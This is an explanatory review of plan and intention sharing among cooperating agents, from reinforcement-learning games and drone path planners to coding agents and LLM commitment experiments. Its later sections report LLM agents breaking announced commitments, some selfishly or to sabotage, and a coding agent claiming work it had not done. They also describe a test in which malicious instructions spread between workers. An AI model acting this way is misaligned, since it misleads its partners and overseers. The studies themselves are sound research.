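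Two further comparisons help explain the advantage. In one, agents used their own imagined future to choose actions but sent nothing. They did worse than agents with Intention Sharing in the two predator-prey tasks where Kim and colleagues tried this, so looking ahead was not enough by itself. In the other, called Comm-OA, agents sent their raw observation and current action but no plan, and did about as well as agents that sent nothing.

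Kim and colleagues attribute the failure of Comm-OA to the one-step delay before messages arrive. In predator-prey, a simpler reason is that every agent can already see all the positions. Neither reason fully explains the failure in the traffic junction. There, the raw observation includes the sender's route, which receivers don't otherwise know and which stays the same until the sender arrives. Perhaps the receivers failed to learn how to use raw data, in which case Comm-OA's results understate what sharing observations can do.

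Trajectories of length 3, 5 and 7 all beat the baselines, although agents learned more slowly with 7. Testing a length of 1 would also have been useful, because it keeps the same network and removes only the future steps. Replacing attention with a plain average hurt performance more than changing the length did. With the average, the four predators learned faster than silent agents but ended up at about the same level. In the three-vehicle junction, the average still helped, but less than attention did.

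Although the method was built for sharing intentions, about a third of the message's attention weight went to the current step. When every predator could see the whole field, the current step received a weight of 0.33, the furthest step 0.20, and the steps between them 0.14 to 0.18. When predators could see only nearby teammates, the current step received 0.32 and the next one 0.22, and the weights then fell to 0.14. This suggests that agents with a limited view have more use for information about the present.

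Kim and colleagues also traced one episode with three predators. At the start, two of them planned to go left. After the first exchange of messages, one kept its plan and the other switched to the prey near the centre.

### A compressed plan against an invented code

*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* compares a plan message like Kim's with an emergent message, which has no meaning except what develops during training. Two agents on a grid must end up on different goals within 200 steps, and each can see only two cells away. In the emergent version, each agent sends one bit per step. In the plan version, each agent simulates three steps ahead and sends eight symbols from an alphabet of eight, or 24 bits. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agents succeeded.

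| Grid | No messages | Emergent bit | Compressed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

These gaps are very large, but the silent agents' scores of zero are suspicious. An agent that sees two cells in each direction could survey the smaller grid in a few dozen moves, so two silent agents following a fixed search pattern should often succeed. The zeros suggest that the silent agents failed to learn, so they are weak evidence that the task requires communication.

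The plan message was also 24 times as large as the emergent one, but enlarging the emergent message did not help here. In separate trials, agents learned to succeed more than 1% of the time only when the message was a single symbol with two or three possible values. With larger messages, they had more codes to search through and the same occasional reward to learn from. The experiments lack a comparison with a 24-bit message that agents compute in a similar network without the imagined steps.

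It is also unclear whether the 24 bits describe a plan. Kim and colleagues trained their predictors to match what happened next, but *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* describes training only on the team's reward, so the imagined states need not resemble the real future. The extra network may have helped partly by encoding the present better. The experiment is small, with two agents and no reported number of training runs, but it shows that a structured message can be much easier to learn than an unstructured one.

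### A cloud of future positions

*Intent-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Informative Path Planning* better isolates what a team gains from sharing plans. Its robots explore a simulated area to map something like gas concentration, and each has a limited travel distance. All robots share their measurements immediately, so they have the same data whether or not they also share their plans.

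Each robot fits a Gaussian to its sampled routes and broadcasts the mean and covariance. On a flat map, this takes two numbers for the centre and three for the size and shape, however long the routes are. A receiver adds up its teammates' Gaussians to get a map of where they are likely to go, and its network can learn to avoid those places or to join its teammates there.

The next table shows the uncertainty remaining in the most interesting areas after three robots finished, so lower is better. The whole area is a square with sides of length 1, and the budget is each robot's travel distance.

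| What robots share | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Budget 4 | Budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 38.75 | 13.39 | 5.61 | 3.27 |
| Measurements and a cloud of route endpoints | 37.43 | 11.55 | 4.56 | 2.82 |
| Measurements and a cloud of all waypoints | 32.85 | 8.25 | 3.66 | 2.34 |

The waypoint clouds reduced the remaining uncertainty by 15% at the smallest budget and by 28% to 38% at the others. With ten robots and a shorter sensor range, the endpoint clouds reduced it by 14% to 20%. *Intent-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Informative Path Planning* treats the measurements-only robots as identical apart from the missing plans. That may not be quite right, because their planner came from earlier work on single robots, so part of the gap could reflect training in a team. Still, this is the most direct evidence here that sharing plans helps a team that already shares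 its view of the world. The gains of 15% to 38% are also more believable than a jump from zero to nearly 100%.

### Forecast action probabilities

The vehicles in *IntNet* broadcast their plans as policy fingerprints. A fingerprint lists the probabilities that a vehicle's policy gives to its five possible actions: speeding up, slowing down, keeping its speed, and changing lane to the left or right. Vehicles exchange messages twice in each time step. In the second exchange, each vehicle sends the fingerprints that its policy would produce for the observations it predicts over the next H steps. The others can then see, for example, that it will probably slow down but might change lane.

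With H set at 2, all the automated vehicles reached their destinations in 97% of highway episodes, 90% of intersection episodes and 93% of lane-merging episodes. Without communication, the figures were 63%, 65% and 10%. The strongest baseline, MAGIC, reached 78%, 75% and 66%. In that earlier system, agents share encoded observations and learn whom to contact. The advantage over both was largest in merging, where one vehicle's choice depends most on what another is about to do.

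MAGIC is close to a control that shares observations but not plans, but IntNet also differs from it in other ways. *IntNet* reports no test that removes only the forecasts. The simulations were also small, with three or four automated vehicles in the main tests and three training runs per method. A test with more vehicles at the intersection compared IntNet only with IC3Net, a weaker baseline than MAGIC in that setting. With four vehicles, 1.1% of IntNet's episodes and 2.2% of IC3Net's included a collision, a difference well within the variation between runs. With ten vehicles, the rates were 5.2% and 15.4%.

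### Goals and sub-tasks from language models

*Towards Collaborative Intelligence* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ReMALIS, a system in which language-model agents tell each other their goals. Each agent's intention has four parts: its current goal, a set of sub-goals, a probability for each possible next sub-goal, and the teammate it would like to handle each sub-goal. A trained network turns this intention into messages for particular teammates, who use them to estimate what the sender intends. Agents can then divide up work that none of them has yet planned in detail, which they could not do by sharing only a short trajectory of movements.

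On the hardest tasks, agents that shared full intentions aligned 62% of their sub-tasks, compared with 17% for agents that did not communicate, and their coordination time fell from 1,198 to 521 milliseconds. Sharing less produced smaller gains. Overall accuracy differed much less. In predicting whether traffic would be smooth, congested or jammed, ReMALIS beat the best alternative by between 0.6 and 2 percentage points at each of four difficulty levels.

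Those small margins are hard to credit to communication, because most of the alternatives were single agents, and a single model can answer a question with three possible labels without any teammates. The text and tables also conflict in places. For example, the text gives the system's score on the full set of web tasks as 55.37%, but the table lists 21.42% for those tasks and 55.37% for the hardest traffic tasks. The study is better read as a proposal for what language-model agents might tell each other than as a measurement of how much doing so helps.

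### Does the message do any work?

Most of these experiments do not establish whether communication caused the higher score. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, named the two checks on a communication channel. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, and positive listening means that those messages change another agent's behaviour.

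Agents can learn to signal their next action even when their partners don't use the signals. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on small games whose payoffs changed every round. Both agents could see the payoffs, and they exchanged messages before acting. One agent learned to send messages that matched its next action, which looks like an announced plan. The researchers then trained new pairs, replacing each message with a random one before delivery. The recipients could not have learned anything from these random messages, yet the senders' original messages still matched their actions about as closely. In games with two actions, the strength of the match was 0.202 with normal messages and 0.198 with random ones.

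The messages matched the actions because the same inner layers of the network fed both, and those layers had already grouped situations by the action each called for. Even an output that had never learned to send messages reflected some of that grouping, with a score of 0.171. When separate networks produced the action and the message, the match almost vanished.

An agent that computes its message from an imagined trajectory will almost always pass a signalling test, because the message depends on the plan by construction. It is therefore more informative to test whether the message changes what other agents do.

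Correlation between one agent's message and another's action can't settle this either. Suppose a lamp that both robots can see turns green when aisle A is clear for robot one. Robot one then says "A", and robot two drives into B because it has seen the lamp. The message matches robot two's action on every trip, yet robot two may have its radio switched off. Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called the causal influence of communication. Hold the situation o fixed, change only the message m, and see how the receiver's probabilities for its actions a change. In its one-step form, the measure is the mutual information

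$$I(m;a \mid o) = \sum_{m,a} p(m \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid o,m)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid o,m)}{p(a \mid o)},$$

where p(m | o) is how often the sender would send m in that situation, π is the receiver's policy, and p(a | o) is the receiver's average behaviour over all those messages. If robot one is equally likely to say "A" or "B" and robot two always takes the other aisle, the result is one bit (with logarithms to base 2). If robot two follows only the lamp, it is zero. In Lowe and colleagues' games, the measure was at or very near its minimum in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight.

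The simplest alternative, blanking out the messages after training, can mislead. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, so performance may drop even if the messages meant nothing. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* applies this test to its emergent one-bit code. Setting every message to 0 lowered success from 89.4% to 88.6% on a small grid that both agents could see completely, and from 31.9% to 30.3% when their vision was limited. The paper also reports that one agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% after a 1, but the positions of the agents and goals could explain both the message and the move. The emergent code therefore contributed very little, which makes it a weak baseline for judging the plan message. The paper does not report a similar test on the plan message.

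Researchers can also help agents out of the babbling equilibrium by adding training biases towards both signalling and listening. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) found that these biases made communication easier to learn in a one-step task and improved performance in a longer one.

Proof that an agent responds to a message does not show that the plan in it was useful, because the agent may be responding to information about the present. A control in which agents share observations but not plans helps rule this out. The path-planning robot experiments had such a control, MAGIC served as a rough one for IntNet, and the two-agent grid experiments had none.

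### What the channel and the forecasts cost

The plan messages in these experiments were small. The table leaves out ReMALIS, whose messages have no comparable fixed size.

| Design | Size of the plan message | Forecasting behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 3 or 5 numbers | 4 imagined steps |
| *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* | 24 bits | 3 imagined steps |
| *Intent-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Informative Path Planning* | 5 numbers | typically 8 routes of 5 waypoints |
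| *IntNet* | 10 probabilities | 2 imagined steps |

If each number takes 32 bits, the largest of these is 320 bits per step. Larger messages can make agents more responsive to them. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measured listening by how well a classifier could predict an agent's action from the messages it received. In a predator-prey game with four agents, wider channels and larger vocabularies generally improved the prediction, and strings of bits did almost as well as continuous numbers. This is a correlation, so the lamp problem applies too. In the two-agent grid, larger messages stopped agents learning at all, so extra capacity helps only if agents can learn to use it.

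If every agent broadcasts to every other, the number of links grows faster than the number of agents. Four agents need 12 one-way links, and ten need 90. IntNet includes a scheduler that decides at each step which vehicles should communicate. At the intersection, it used 41% of the possible links on average, and the success rate was 88%, compared with 86% when all links were open, so most of the links were unnecessary in that test. The 41% figure does not count any data the scheduler needs to choose the links.

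Distance can also cut communication between robots. Robots that shared waypoint clouds and followed the best of their sampled routes finished with an uncertainty of 7.76 at a budget of 3 when they could all communicate. This rose to 11.39 when messages reached 0.6 of the area's width and to 16.04 when they reached 0.3. The robots lost their teammates' measurements as well as their plans, so losing the plans explains only part of the increase. At a range of 0.3, robots that shared only measurements finished with a higher uncertainty of 25.35.

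Forecasting also takes computation. A robot that forecasts eight routes of five waypoints each must run its policy about 40 times for one message, while a robot that only reacts runs it once to choose its next move. Several rounds of messages also add delay. Wang and colleagues describe MACI, a system in which neighbours exchange imagined futures repeatedly before they act. They expect the extra messages to be worthwhile because the agents agree sooner and so need less practice in the environment.

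A longer forecast takes more computation and is less likely to be right. If each imagined step had a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a five-step forecast would be entirely correct 59% of the time and a nine-step forecast 39%. The forecast is even less reliable when teammates replan, because it assumes they will keep behaving as they do now. IntNet's success rate in lane merging fell when the forecast went beyond two steps.

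How quickly a longer forecast becomes harmful depends on how the agents summarise it. At a budget of 3, the endpoint clouds worked best with routes of three waypoints, at 11.55, and got worse with six (12.53) and nine (12.61). The waypoint clouds improved from 9.65 with three waypoints to 8.43 with six, then worsened to 8.92 with nine. The paper's explanation is that attention lets robots pick out the parts of a cloud they can trust. The waypoint clouds probably also help because they include the near, reliable waypoints, while an endpoint cloud keeps only the least certain point of each route.

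An agent can also use the measured accuracy of its predictions to decide how far ahead to rely on them. Wang and colleagues describe AORPO, a method for agents that train on imagined play. Each agent predicts a teammate's actions with its own model for as many steps as the model's error allows, then asks the teammate what it would do. This limits communication to the steps where the agent's own predictions are poor.

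### Intent sharing between road vehicles

Vehicle engineers separate observations from plans in much the same way. In 2020, SAE International, which sets engineering standards, published J3216, a taxonomy that defines four classes of cooperative driving. In status-sharing, a vehicle reports its own state and what it perceives around it. In intent-sharing, it reports what it plans to do, which others can use in their own planning. In agreement-seeking, vehicles exchange messages to agree on a plan. In prescriptive cooperation, one party gives directions and the others follow them.

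Suppose a car wants to merge in front of a truck. With status-sharing, the truck learns the car's position and speed but has to guess what the car will do next. With intent-sharing, the car can announce that it will change lanes in three seconds, which gives the truck time to open a gap. But the truck has not promised to open one, and the car will not know whether the truck agrees unless they exchange further messages, which is called agreement-seeking.

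IntNet's vehicles combine status-sharing with intent-sharing, since they exchange encoded observations and then forecasts. Its lead over MAGIC in simulated lane merging, 93% to 66%, is therefore a rough estimate of what sharing intent can add to sharing status. J3216 only defines terms, so engineers still have to choose how large the message is, how far ahead it looks and how often a vehicle updates it.

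## Why can honest announcements still cause miscoordination?

Two cars reach a crossroads at the same moment on different roads. Each intends to let the other go first and truthfully announces "wait". Each then hears that the other is waiting and drives on, and they collide. Both cars wanted the same outcome and their announcements were true when made, but each car changed its plan after hearing the other's. The example comes from *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest*, which studies teams whose agents share one reward.

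Suppose the team earns 1 if one car moves and the other waits, 0 if both wait, and −10 if both move. If the cars cannot communicate and have no rule about who goes first, each can only move with some probability p. Their average is then

$$2p(1-p) - 10p^2,$$

which is highest at p = 1/12, where it comes to about 0.08. The cars nearly always wait, because a collision is so expensive.

Miscoordination can occur when both cars announce an action at the same time and each replies as if the other's announcement will stand. If both announce "wait", both move and the team gets −10. If both announce "move", both wait and the team gets 0. The team earns 1 only when the announcements differ. If each car announces "move" with a cautious probability of 1/12, both announce "wait" 84% of the time and the team averages −8.25, far worse than with no messages. A second round of announcements would not help,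 because cars that switch actions together would keep switching together.

With one-sided sharing, car one chooses an action, announces it and sticks to it. Car two hears the announcement and does the opposite, so the team earns 1 every time.

Simultaneous announcements are harmful here because of how the cars reply to them. If the cars followed Farrell's rule, which ignores announcements that clash, and each chose its announcement by coin toss, they would average 0.54. Learning agents could discover a rule like this, but non-stationarity would make that harder.

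### What counts as a mismatch

In the paper's notation, agent 1 first forms an intention from its own observation, ũ₁ = π(o₁). After hearing agent 2's intention, it chooses its final action, u₁ = π(o₁, ũ₂). The paper uses the term "message deceiving" for any case in which ũ₁ ≠ u₁ or ũ₂ ≠ u₂. This is an announcement mismatch, and it does not require any intent to deceive. It can lead to miscoordination when

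$$Q(u_1, u_2) < Q(\tilde u_1, \tilde u_2),$$

where Q is the team's expected return. At the crossroads, two cars that announce "wait" and then move turn a 0 into a −10. Two cars that announce "move" and then wait also break their word, but this saves them from a crash.

The paper compared no sharing, full sharing and one-sided sharing in small games in which two agents act once and receive the same reward. Agents with one-sided sharing reliably found the best pair of actions. Agents with no sharing or full sharing had unstable results and did not find it, which the paper attributes to changing policies and message deceiving. A simpler explanation for the agents with no sharing is that all agents explored by acting completely at random. For example, a car facing another car that moves half the time earns −4.5 on average by moving and 0.5 by waiting, so two cars that share nothing would both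 learn to wait. With one-sided sharing, the follower knows the leader's action and can learn the right reply to each one.

### Letting plans flow one way

Two agents only need to agree on which of them leads. For larger teams, the paper proposes a leader-follower forest, a set of trees in which plans travel only from leaders to followers. The agents rebuild it at every step because the best leader depends on the situation.

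An attention network first compares the agents' observations and intentions. It produces a weight wᵢⱼ for how much agent i's decision depends on agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Each agent then gets a score equal to how much the others depend on it minus how much it depends on them:

$$\rho_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ji} - \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}.$$

Suppose cars 1 and 2 meet at one crossroads while cars 3 and 4 meet at another, and the network gives these weights.

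| | on car 1 | on car 2 | on car 3 | on car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 depends** | – | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Car 2 depends** | 0.8 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Car 3 depends** | 0.3 | 0.1 | – | 0.6 |
| **Car 4 depends** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | – |
| **Score ρ of the car in this column** | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Car 1 has the highest score and becomes the first leader. Of the unplaced cars, car 2 depends most on a car already in the forest, with a weight of 0.8 on car 1. Car 2 doesn't depend more on any other car, so it becomes car 1's follower. The next candidate is car 3, with a weight of 0.3 on car 1. But car 3 depends more on car 4, so the algorithm rejects the link and starts a new tree with the highest-scoring car left, which is also car 3. Car 4 then becomes car 3's follower.

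A leader chooses its action before sending it and may not change it during that step, so its message is a commitment. Each follower receives the plans of every agent above it in its tree, chooses its own action, and passes that choice down. An agent never sends its plan to an agent whose plan it is waiting for. All agents still share their observations with the whole team.

The paper tested the forest on a predator-prey game with eight predators on a 10 × 10 grid. To earn 10 points for the team, two adjacent predators must try to catch a prey at the same moment. If a predator tries alone, the team incurs a penalty. The game resembles a stag hunt, because a predator should act only if it is confident that another will join it. Teams with the forest learned quickly and reliably at every penalty tested. CommNet, an older method in which agents share their observations, failed once the penalty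 reached 1.25 points. Kim and colleagues' Intention Sharing failed too, although its agents also broadcast their plans.

On four difficult battle maps from the video game StarCraft II, teams with the forest also won more often than teams using any of the five other communication methods. The paper gives these results as learning curves averaged over five runs, without exact figures.

In one comparison, agents in a fixed order each passed their plan to those after them, which achieved part of the gain. On the StarCraft maps, this worked better than sending no messages. In the predator-prey game with a penalty of 2.25, it learned faster than the forest at first but finished lower. Agents that all exchanged plans through attention did poorly, which supports the view that one-way sharing matters more than the amount shared.

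One-way sharing takes time because followers must wait for their leaders to decide. In a line of eight agents, the last one waits for seven decisions. The researchers therefore limited the forest's depth to three in the main experiments, moving any agent below that level to a new leader nearer the top. Leaders also have to choose without hearing their followers' plans, although they receive the followers' observations.

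A shallow forest creates another risk, because two followers of the same leader do not hear each other's plans. If car 1 truthfully announces "wait" and cars 2 and 3 are both its followers, they may both drive into the junction and collide.

### When a true message arrives too late

A plan that never changes can still cause a collision if the receiver hears about it after making its own plan. *MADER* (Tordesillas and How, 2020) presents a planner for drones that broadcast the paths they have committed to. Each drone plans without waiting for the others. It first computes a path that avoids all the committed paths it knows about, then checks that path against any others that arrived during the computation. If another path arrived during this check, the drone starts again. Otherwise, it commits to its path and broadcasts it.

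This procedure is safe if messages arrive instantly and no two drones commit at exactly the same moment, which Tordesillas and How assumed. But suppose drone A commits to a path and its message takes 50 milliseconds to reach drone B. If B finishes its recheck 10 milliseconds after A commits, it finds no conflict and may commit to a path that crosses A's. Both drones then broadcast their paths accurately, but each message arrives after the other drone has committed.

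*Robust MADER* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2022) fixed this by separating the announcement from the commitment. A drone broadcasts its new path as a proposal but keeps flying its old one, which is known to be safe. During a waiting period called the delay check, it repeatedly compares the proposal with incoming messages. If it finds a conflict, it discards the proposal and plans again; otherwise, it commits to the new path and broadcasts that decision. Until then, other drones must avoid both its old path and its proposed one.

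The delay check's length, δ_DC, must be at least the longest possible message delay, δ_max. If drone A publishes a proposal at time t_A and drone B publishes one at the same time or later, at t_B, then A's message arrives by t_A + δ_max, and B keeps checking until t_B + δ_DC. When δ_DC is at least δ_max, B always receives A's proposal before committing to its own.

Sometimes both drones notice the conflict. In one of the 2022 test flights, two drones published conflicting paths 10 milliseconds apart, and both withdrew them. They lost time but avoided a collision, because each still had a safe path to fly.

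Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023), in an extended version of *Robust MADER*, simulated ten drones swapping places across a circle. They added a fixed delay to every message and ran 100 simulations at each setting. The table shows the share of simulations without a collision.

| Added delay (ms) | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADER | 95% | 92% | 87% | 72% | 70% |
| Robust MADER | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
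| EDG-Team | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

MADER had collisions even with no added delay, because the simulated messages still took time to arrive. Its failure rate depends heavily on the setup. In the 2022 simulations, which used different settings and code, it had collisions in 15%, 38% and 42% of runs at the three shortest delays, while Robust MADER again had none. EDG-Team did almost as well as Robust MADER, but its agents are less independent because it switches to a central planner in crowded areas.

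The extra safety slows the drones down. In another 2023 test, with ten moving obstacles and an added delay of 50 milliseconds, Robust MADER's drones took 15.81 seconds on average to reach their goals, compared with 10.47 seconds for MADER's. MADER avoided collisions in 99 of those 100 simulations, so Robust MADER prevented one failure in a hundred but made flights about 50% longer. The added safety may justify the longer flights for expensive drones flying near people, but not for small drones that can survive a bump.

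The researchers also flew six real drones with each planner, in five flights of about a minute each. A separate safety system detected seven potential collisions with MADER and none with Robust MADER. When the drones later communicated directly, without a router, some messages took much longer than usual. The 50-millisecond delay check was too short about a quarter of the time, so safety was no longer guaranteed, though no collisions occurred. A longer check would have restored the guarantee but delayed every new plan. Robust MADER does not handle lost messages, and no length of check would protect against them.

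### Coding agents that talk and still clash

Language-model agents can explain their plans in ordinary language, ask questions and negotiate. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps them work on the same software. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents work on a real open-source project, and each has one new feature to add. The researchers had written a version of the code that contains both features, so the two are compatible, but they often require changes to the same lines.

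Each agent works on its own copy of the project and cannot see the other's changes. The agents can message each other at any time, and each message appears before the recipient's next step. When both agents finish, the researchers merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, a single agent implements both features alone. The table shows how many tasks each model completed.

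| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 | 87 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 | 30 |

Across all five models, pairs completed 54% as many tasks as single agents. The two strongest models completed almost half the tasks alone but about a quarter in pairs. Some of this gap arises because paired agents work in separate copies, while a single agent can see all of its own work and has nothing to merge. The comparison therefore measures how much performance drops when the work is split under these conditions, and poor communication accounts for only part of that drop.

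Khatua and colleagues isolated the effect of communication by rerunning the pairs without the message tool. Average success was 17.6% without messages and 17.1% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet agents with the tool spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages.

The messages reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, because agents told each other which lines they were going to edit. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. This is a correlation, and agents that plan early may also be better at the task in other ways. But the combined code can still fail when agents edit different lines. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly where each would edit but never discussed which parameter values their code should use, and the combined program failed.

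To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read the records of 50 failed attempts and assigned each one a main cause.

- Expectation (42%): an agent was told about its partner's work but acted as if that work did not exist. In one example, an agent knew where its partner would add some code but went ahead as if the code would not be there.
- Commitment (32%): an agent failed to do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code.
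- Communication (26%): the agents never exchanged the information they needed. One asked its partner which approach it preferred and got no answer.

Fifty cases are too few to establish which cause is most common, and the categories depend on the researchers' judgement. Still, in about three quarters of the cases, the agents had exchanged a plan or a promise before the failure. Expectation failures are almost the opposite of the crossroads problem, because the agents ignored announcements that stayed true, whereas the cars relied on announcements that stopped being true. Commitment failures are mismatches between what an agent promised and what it did, but missing code does not show that the agent ever meant to break its promise.

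Successful pairs tended to make specific agreements and confirm them. They divided the work by role or by exact line numbers, or one agent proposed complete alternatives and the other chose between them. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents need promises their partners can check, such as a pasted function signature, because neither agent can inspect the other's copy.

### Checking the work against the promise

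*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) moves this checking from the agents to the harness, the software that carries out the agents' commands and returns the results. The agents can write only structured records, not free-form messages to each other. The harness stores these records and acts on them.

A contract is a kind of record that describes how a piece of code will connect to the rest of the program, for example by giving a function's name, inputs and return type. The harness uses a contract in three ways.

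1. It creates a placeholder for the promised code, so that other agents can start building on it before it exists.
2. When the responsible agent submits the real code, the harness compares it with the contract and rejects it if it finds a definite mismatch. The agent must then correct the code or revise the contract.
3. If an agent revises a contract, the harness notifies every agent registered as relying on the changed part. Those agents cannot finish until they have read the new version.

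The first and third steps address expectation failures, and the second addresses commitment failures. The third is also an alternative to the leader-follower forest. Agents may change their plans after announcing them, as long as everyone who relied on the old plan reads the new one before finishing. A second kind of record holds useful discoveries, which the harness shows to other agents when they open the relevant code.

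Xue and colleagues tested AECP on 172 tasks in which agents built whole Python projects from written descriptions. They used five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each team had three workers, and the score was the average share of hidden tests that the finished code passed. AECP teams scored 0.521, and single agents scored 0.471. AECP teams scored 28.2% higher than teams that used free-form messages and 8.5% higher than teams whose workers were isolated while a manager combined their code. They took 16.5% less time than the free-form teams and 24.9% less than the isolated teams.

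The teams with free-form messages scored about 0.41 on average, less than a single agent did. Khatua and colleagues had found that older models did worse when they split up work, and these newer models did too, even though the teams shared one workspace and could see each other's files.

In runs with Claude Opus 4.6 on the largest set of tasks, the harness rejected 16% of submissions, so broken contracts were fairly common. But Xue and colleagues did not measure how much of the higher score came from contracts and how much from shared discoveries. When they added the two features one at a time, they reported the savings in tokens, the units of text a model processes.

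AECP teams used 46% more tokens than single agents but did not always score higher. In one run that sorted tasks by difficulty, a single agent scored highest on the easy tasks and slightly higher than AECP on the medium ones, while AECP scored highest on the hard ones. When a lead agent chose the number of workers for each task, it assigned only one worker to 39 of the 104 tasks. This cut the average time by 18.6% without changing the average score.

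Removing free-form messages also closed one route for attacks. Xue and colleagues gave one worker malicious instructions to pass on in 20 test cases. The instructions reached other workers in 19 cases with free-form messages and in none with AECP. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could hide instructions in the records or in the shared code.

The researchers did not run AECP on CooperBench, so its effect on those failures is unknown. Its contract check covers only the form of the code and leaves its behaviour to the workers' own tests, so a function with the right name and inputs can pass the check and still return the wrong answer. The check also ignores the default values of a function's inputs, so it could miss a disagreement over parameter values like the one that caused the pair to fail even though they had agreed on every line number.

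## Do language-model agents do what they announce?

CooperBench did not establish why coding agents failed to deliver what they had promised, and some may have been unable to write the code. Simple games rule out inability, because any language model can order the cheap dish after announcing that it will. The payoffs also show who gains if it orders something else.

### Announcements that researchers assigned

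Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six games, each played once in groups of three to five. In three of the games, each player chooses between two actions. Diners who split the bill equally order a cheap or an expensive dish. People go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half of them turn up, or stay at home. Group members volunteer to take a small loss, or hold back and risk a large one if nobody volunteers. In the other three games, each player chooses, on a scale from 0 to 5, how many fish to take from a shared lake, how many tokens to put into a common pool, or how much effort to put into a joint project.

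In each test, one model received the rules, an announcement it had supposedly made, and announcements from fictitious other players. It then chose its real action. The researchers tested every distinct combination of announcements five times and took the model's most frequent answer for each. On average, the model's action differed from its announcement in 56.6% of cases. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, at 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, at 68.2%.

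Shi and colleagues deliberately assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same opportunities to deviate, and the test would measure willingness to deviate separately from skill at choosing what to say. They add that a model that breaks a commitment written for it would probably also break one it wrote itself. This is doubtful, because an agent that writes its own announcement can choose one it is willing to carry out. An assigned announcement may make no sense to carry out. For example, everyone's reward in the joint project depends on the lowest effort in the group, so a player assigned an announcement of 5 would waste effort by keeping it when someone else has announced 1.

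The 56.6% deviation rate should also be compared with that of a model that ignores its announcement and picks whichever action it thinks best. Because the researchers paired each situation with every possible announcement, such a model would match its announcement by chance half the time in the three two-action games and a sixth of the time in the three six-action games. It would therefore deviate 50% of the time in the first group and 83% in the second, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini deviated at exactly these rates, in each game and on average. The average model kept its announcements only a little more often than a model that ignored them would. This suggests that assigned announcements have little effect on what these models do, which is a weaker finding than that the models are ready to betray.

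### Who gains from a deviation

Shi and colleagues sorted deviations by their effect on the agent and on the group. The last column shows, for each kind of deviation, how often the models took it when it was available.

| Deviation | Agent's payoff | Group's outcome | Taken when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | Same or better | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Same or lower | Better | 27.7% |
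| Sabotaging | Same or lower | Same or worse | 19.3% |

Breaking an announcement can help everyone. Suppose a model shares a lake with two others, and the lake collapses, leaving all three with nothing, if they take more than 9 fish in total. The others have each announced 4 fish, and the model's assigned announcement is 2. If all three do what they announced, they take 10 fish and the lake collapses. If the model takes 1 fish instead, the lake survives and the model earns 1, which is a win-win deviation. If it takes none, it earns nothing but the others keep their catch, which is an altruistic deviation.

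However, each deviation is labelled as if everyone else keeps their word. If all three agents announce 1 fish, each can reason that the others will take 2 in total, so it can safely take 5. Each deviation is then labelled win-win, but together the agents take 15 fish and the lake collapses. A test with only one real agent cannot reveal this problem.

With three players in the bar game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of its assigned announcement in every case. Half of these switches would have lowered its payoff if the others had done as they announced, though it may have expected them to change their plans too. The overall deviation rate does not distinguish such switches from profitable ones.

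Shi and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 to rate how far the models' explanations for 20,428 deviations acknowledged the broken announcements. About half didn't mention them, though the share ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. The researchers conclude that most of the deviations look like unreflective payoff maximisation, and that safety measures aimed at explicitly deceptive reasoning could miss them.

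These explanations are weak evidence about what produced the choice. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and some developers filter the reasoning their models display. Qwen3-30B argued for keeping its announcement of 0 fish and concluded that 0 was best, but its recorded action was 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it had announced 0 fish to encourage the others to catch more, but the researchers had assigned that announcement. The judge gave this explanation the highest score for strategic awareness.

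### Announcements that the models wrote

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the agents write their own announcements. They used the same six games, but with five real agents playing ten rounds. In each round, every agent first writes a private plan that includes its intended action. The agents then announce their actions one after another, so later speakers see the earlier announcements. Each agent then chooses its real action in private. After seeing everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs, each agent rates its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5, and it rereads these scores before planning the next round.

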